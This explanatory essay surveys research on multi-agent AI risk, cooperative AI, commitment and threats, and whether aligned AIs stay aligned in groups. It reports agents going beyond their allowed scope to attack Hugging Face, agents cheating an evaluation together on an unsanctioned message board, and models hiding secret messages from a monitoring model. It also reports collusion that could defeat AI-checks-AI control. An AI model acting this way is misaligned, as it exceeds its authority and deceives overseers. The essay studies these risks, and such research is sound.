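A participant in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wondered whether Kulveit and colleagues doubted that everyone would get an AI that represented their interests, even if this was technically easy, or thought that people would lose power even with such AIs. The doubt about access is mainly political, and critics of the paper can accept it without changing their minds about alignment. The second, more pessimistic view directly challenges Kosoy and Shulman.

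One defender of the paper argued that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. People could still lose power if each AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts in a way that isn't terrible. They couldn't if each AI carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but almost nobody working on aligning a chatbot with its user is attempting that. Another defender imagined an intent-aligned AI offering to build its owner a successor that had advantages but only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner under pressure from competitors might accept. If each successor made the same offer and its owner always accepted, the chance that every AI in the chain was aligned would fall below half after seven replacements. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, an aligned AI can build a misaligned one while trying not to.

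The critic also tried to build the most convincing version of the paper's argument. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for particular customers. The AIs are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and those who insist on honest ones use AI less and lose influence. The critic found this more persuasive than expected but doubted that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of fast AIs would be working on alignment for years. Those AIs would probably either solve alignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

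That critic would leave most of the problem until later, because people facing a gradual danger have time to understand it and AIs to help them. Kulveit and colleagues' reply follows from the mechanism they describe. If people lose money, reliable information and votes that matter at the same time, they will understand the problem better each year but be less able to do anything about it.

### Whether groups of aligned AIs stay aligned

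Großmann claims more generally that alignment does not "compose". Aligning every AI in a group doesn't guarantee that the group is aligned, and aligning the group doesn't guarantee good results once it deals with people and institutions. For instance, a public body may rely on objections and applications taking time to write. If AIs can write them almost instantly, they can overwhelm the body while each does exactly what its user wants. The harm is modest and officials could respond with fees or limits, but this case, unlike the production web, clearly involves no disobedient AI.

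The evidence from experiments is less clear. In one 2026 study that Großmann describes, researchers compared individual models with teams of models, all trained to follow the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. The teams were better at achieving business goals and worse at following the principles. In another, agents conformed to one another until the group adopted the opposite of the position each had started with. In a third, agents with a shared goal began pursuing conflicting goals when they could talk privately, though those that discussed colluding didn't always collude.

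Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so Christiano's question remains unanswered. If the operator wanted money, a team that earned more of it by behaving less ethically might even count as better aligned by Christiano's definition.

A real incident is just as hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". METR called this misalignment, and Christiano and Kosoy could fairly agree, because the agent knew its operator hadn't intended what it was doing. But since the other agents' behavior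 was one of its reasons, testing that agent alone might never have revealed the problem.

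## Cooperative AI and multi-agent safety: research that starts from many AIs

Developers usually test one AI system at a time, although many of these systems will interact once they are in use. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) want developers to test groups of AIs as well. Theirs is one of four research programmes from 2020 to 2025 that come closest to what people might have studied if they had expected many powerful AIs from the start. Yet only one of the four starts from a forecast of how AGI will arrive.

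The earliest research agenda came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) asks how very capable AIs, or people relying on them, could avoid wars, extortion and other costly failures to cooperate. Clifton doesn't predict that several powers will compete, and writes that a single dominant one looks safer at first sight because it would have nobody left to fight. The Center chose the topic mainly for moral reasons, explaining in a preface that threats by powerful AIs, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of future suffering. One critic accepted this reasoning for people who care overwhelmingly about suffering, but thought everyone else would do more good by working on the problem of AIs that are indifferent to humans.

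*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, starts from people's constant failure to cooperate when they would all gain by it, as in traffic or in preparing for pandemics. They thought AI research had concentrated on making individual agents cleverer, and should also help people and machines cooperate. They divide the necessary abilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen it, and to warn the cars behind about debris. A driver may let another car into the lane only if that car can commit to moving on. A city could build an institution, such as congestion charges, that makes drivers better off as a group.

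None of this requires superintelligence. Dafoe and colleagues prepared their agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By 2025, Hammond and colleagues were calling cooperative AI an emerging subfield.

In their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues expect huge numbers of AI agents to interact because agents are useful and easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. They say researchers have neglected these interactions because advanced multi-agent systems were still rare and even a single AI presented many unsolved problems. Their explanation is close to Critch and Krueger's, and they don't mention a forecast that one AI would win.

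Tomašev and colleagues, who do blame the expectation of a single AGI, think general intelligence could instead first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI". Like Drexler's services, the agents would divide up the work. They argue that the best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and pay for ways to combine them. The network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because there would be no single new model to test.

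Part of this case has weakened since December 2025. The paper cites evidence that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In November 2026, METR put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours. A more capable model depends less on other agents to fill the gaps in its skills. But the argument from cost still holds, and Tomašev and colleagues think research on groups of agents is crucial even if AGI first arrives as one system.

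### Promises and threats

Much of the theory in Clifton's agenda comes from research on why countries go to war. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. War is therefore worth, on average, 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker one. If both trusted the same simulation of the war, they could run it and give the territory to the simulated winner. They would then get 60 and 40 on average, without fighting.

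This works only if the loser keeps its promise and the countries agree about their chances. Suppose each has secret weapons, and one puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent while the other puts its own at 60. If each still loses 20 by fighting, they expect 50 and 40 from a war, so both would accept a split of 55 and 45. If each loses only 10, they expect 60 and 50. These add up to 110, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. AI that reduced the losses from war could therefore make wars harder to avoid.

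AIs might be better than governments at keeping promises, because they could let others inspect their code, as FairBot does. Clifton wants to extend this work beyond two players and to cases where each side can see only part of the other's program. But AIs that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

In one of Clifton's examples, if the target of a threat gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A threatener that can back down has no reason to accept the loss of 2 once the target has refused, so the target can safely refuse. If the threatener has visibly made it impossible to back down, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 10.

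Both sides then have a reason to commit first. Clifton compares them to two drivers heading straight for each other, each of whom could win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but both lose 10 if they crash. In the equilibrium where they choose independently, each drives on with a probability of 10 per cent. On average, they crash once in every hundred games and each loses 0.1 per game.

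An AI could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if its rival refuses a particular compromise. This fails if the two AIs have different ideas of a fair compromise. Suppose one deal gives them 8 and 2, another gives them 5 and 4, and they get nothing if they disagree. An AI that maximises the total prefers the first deal, since 10 is more than 9. One that follows the mathematician John Nash's rule, which here means maximising the product of the two gains, prefers the second, since 20 is more than 16. Although both AIs are trying to be fair, they could still fail to agree and get nothing.

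Clifton also describes a defence called a *surrogate goal*. The target sends an AI representative with an extra goal that the target doesn't care about, such as preserving a worthless file. The threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against the file (1.9) than by carrying out the original threat (2). If the representative gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses, the threatener destroys the file and the target loses nothing. The table shows the average results if the representative gives in nine times out of ten.

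| What the threatener threatens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Something the target values | −5.5 | +4.30 |
| The worthless file | −4.5 | +4.31 |

The threatener has a small reason to choose the file, and the target is better off by 1. But the target would now like its representative to always refuse, and if the threatener suspects it will refuse, the file is no longer worth threatening. The representative must therefore convincingly care about the file as much as the target cares about the real thing. A person could hardly prove this to a threatener, but an AI might be able to if others could reliably read its goals.

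Clifton warns that research on commitment could help people who make threats. Hammond and colleagues add that a binding threat can be carried out by mistake. Their example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. People would have had little chance to stop it, which made it more frightening to an enemy but would also have made a false alarm more dangerous.

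### Agents that fail together

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the AIs' goals and by how people want the AIs to behave. In *conflict*, AIs with different goals fail to reach a deal that would have been better for all of them. In *miscoordination*, AIs fail to coordinate even though they share a goal. In *collusion*, AIs cooperate when people want them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The conflicting rules made some failures almost certain, and a quick message between the cars could have prevented many of them. But testing either model alone under its own country's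 rules would not have revealed the problem.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" argues that miscoordination should become less common as AIs get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable AI can also be better at pursuing its owner's interests against everyone else's. The paper describes a benchmark that tested whether 15 language models could share fish stocks, pastures and limits on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from running out only 54 per cent of the time. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

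Their report also lists seven conditions that can lead to these failures. Most of them affect human groups too, but AIs act faster and are much easier to copy.

| Risk factor | An example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer can't trust the seller of a used car, so a good sale falls through |
| Network effects | Agents pass on a false claim until most of the network accepts it |
| Selection pressures | Competition rewards agents that behave aggressively |
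| Destabilising dynamics | Trading programs react to each other and prices crash |
| Commitment and trust | An agent makes a threat that nobody can withdraw |
| Emergent agency | Several models carry out one harmless-looking step each of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | An attack on one agent spreads to the agents it talks to |

### Collusion, and the case against better cooperation

German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other. They were serving the stations' owners well, so aligning each more closely with its owner wouldn't have helped drivers.

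Collusion could also defeat methods for controlling a single powerful AI. Many of these methods use a second AI to check the first, which makes them multi-agent systems even if their designers think of them as research on one AI. If the second AI were dishonest, it could tell people what they expected to hear. In one experiment, a language model tried to pass a secret message to another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all.

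One objection to cooperative AI is that it might teach AIs to work together against people. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that groups can use cooperation to exclude others, and that the skills it requires are similar to those needed for coercion. Critch had a similar worry when he gave research on training several AIs together a low score for helpfulness.

Good cooperation between AIs can be hard to tell from bad. In an example from *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025), AIs working for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to get medical supplies to earthquake victims. They all want to deliver the aid, but each government wants its own citizens to come first. The AIs could agree on a plan that satisfies everyone they represent but leaves the neediest people waiting. Carichon and colleagues conclude that an agent in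 a group should count as aligned only if it also respects other people's values and humanity's well-being. This would rule out the unfair plan, but it brings back the question of how to weigh people's conflicting wishes, which Christiano deliberately left out of his definition.

Hammond and colleagues suggest concentrating on methods that help honest agents more than extortionists. Permanent identities, for instance, would let agents build reputations. An extortionist could build one too, but only by carrying out threats even when doing so harms it, and by avoiding punishment afterwards. Developers could also reword the messages between AIs to destroy hidden codes, but this may not be enough, since the hidden marks that identify text as AI-written often survive rewording. Drexler thought it would be easy to prevent collusion by limiting how AIs communicate and what they learn. According to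 Hammond and colleagues, though, hardly anyone has checked whether such limits would protect the methods that use one AI to oversee another.

A better reply starts from the German petrol stations, where nobody seems to have taught the algorithms to collude. AIs may therefore learn to collude whether or not researchers study cooperation. This is a strong argument for research on detecting collusion, but a much weaker one for giving AIs new ways to make binding agreements, which could be just as useful to a cartel.

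### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues would rely heavily on the rules under which agents trade to keep them safe. They want agents to work in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and the financial system, with people checking any action that affects the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev co-wrote, points out that such a market could also arise without planning. If it also had no barriers separating it from the ordinary economy, AI agents would simply be taking part in that economy, which is what will happen by default.

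In the controlled version, each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and so would any agents it created. Before taking on risky work, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI judged its behaviour malicious or negligent. It would pay a fee for cluttering a shared database with text that was, say, 95 per cent the same as existing entries. If activity surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow the agents down or stop them, as stock exchanges do in a crash. Overseers would keep some of the triggers secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

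The overseers would also look for groups of agents that kept working together and suddenly started to solve much harder problems, which might be the first sign of a patchwork AGI. If such a group became too powerful, the overseers could limit its computing power or cut it off from other parts of the market.

Most of these ideas are familiar from economics and regulation, and so are the objections to them. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer a competitor with fewer checks. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. People may not be able to check millions of transactions, and a market cut off from the world isn't much use. Whoever runs the central register and the off switches would also have enormous power, and a company or the agents themselves might take control of both.

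Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions more easily than hidden thoughts. If so, having many AIs, usually seen as a worry, would be a reason for hope. But their argument depends on the transactions being visible, and the experiment with secret messages suggests that some wouldn't be. They propose a design but don't test it, and they acknowledge that many of the measures still need a lot of development.

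### One company's agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that this research matters even if a single company wins, because all the agents involved were OpenAI's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their count of over 70,000 messages and files. The agents used the board to help each other cheat in their evaluation, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and 700 of them joined the attack.

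None of this required a rival developer or a competing superintelligence. A company that had won the race and ran thousands of agents would still need to know whether they were colluding, spreading errors or communicating in secret. It would have less use for research on threats and bargaining between AIs with different owners. Expecting a single winner is therefore a reason to neglect only part of the multi-agent agenda.

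### What carries over from research on one AI

Tomašev and colleagues are the strongest critics of designing safety methods for a single AI, but they would still require most of those methods in the market they propose. Each agent would have to be aligned, resistant to manipulation and easy to interrupt before it could trade. Other tools from single-AI research have an additional use when there are several AIs.

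| Research on | Use with one AI | Further use with several |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People check what the AI is trying to do | An AI's rivals check that its promise is genuine |
| Honesty | The AI tells its user the truth | AIs can believe each other during negotiations |
| Interruption | People can stop the AI | People can also stop work it has passed to others |
| Adversarial testing | Testers imitate a malicious user | Testers look for harm that takes several agents |

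So researchers who expected many AIs from the start would probably have done much of the same work. They would also have had to study commitment, collusion and markets, and might have begun studying them sooner.

It's hard to tell how small this extra field is. Hammond and colleagues write that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single AI, often with a single human, but they support this judgment with examples instead of a count of papers, researchers or money. They mention funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and the US National Science Foundation. Their report has 44 authors, which suggests a reasonably large community, though the programmes share some members. Clifton is one of the 44, and so are two of the five people who wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*.

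Researchers' choices also depend on what they fear. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that people use "AI alignment" for at least three aims: making an AI do its task reliably, keeping it from harming society, and preventing it from taking over. These aims can conflict. A researcher who worries about misinformation will want to stop a model from making things up, but one who worries about a takeover may object that this makes the model more competent, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad.

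This supports the general idea that assumptions about the future shape research, but Jha and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to whether people fear incompetent AIs or competent ones with the wrong goals. Neither fear implies a particular number of AIs.
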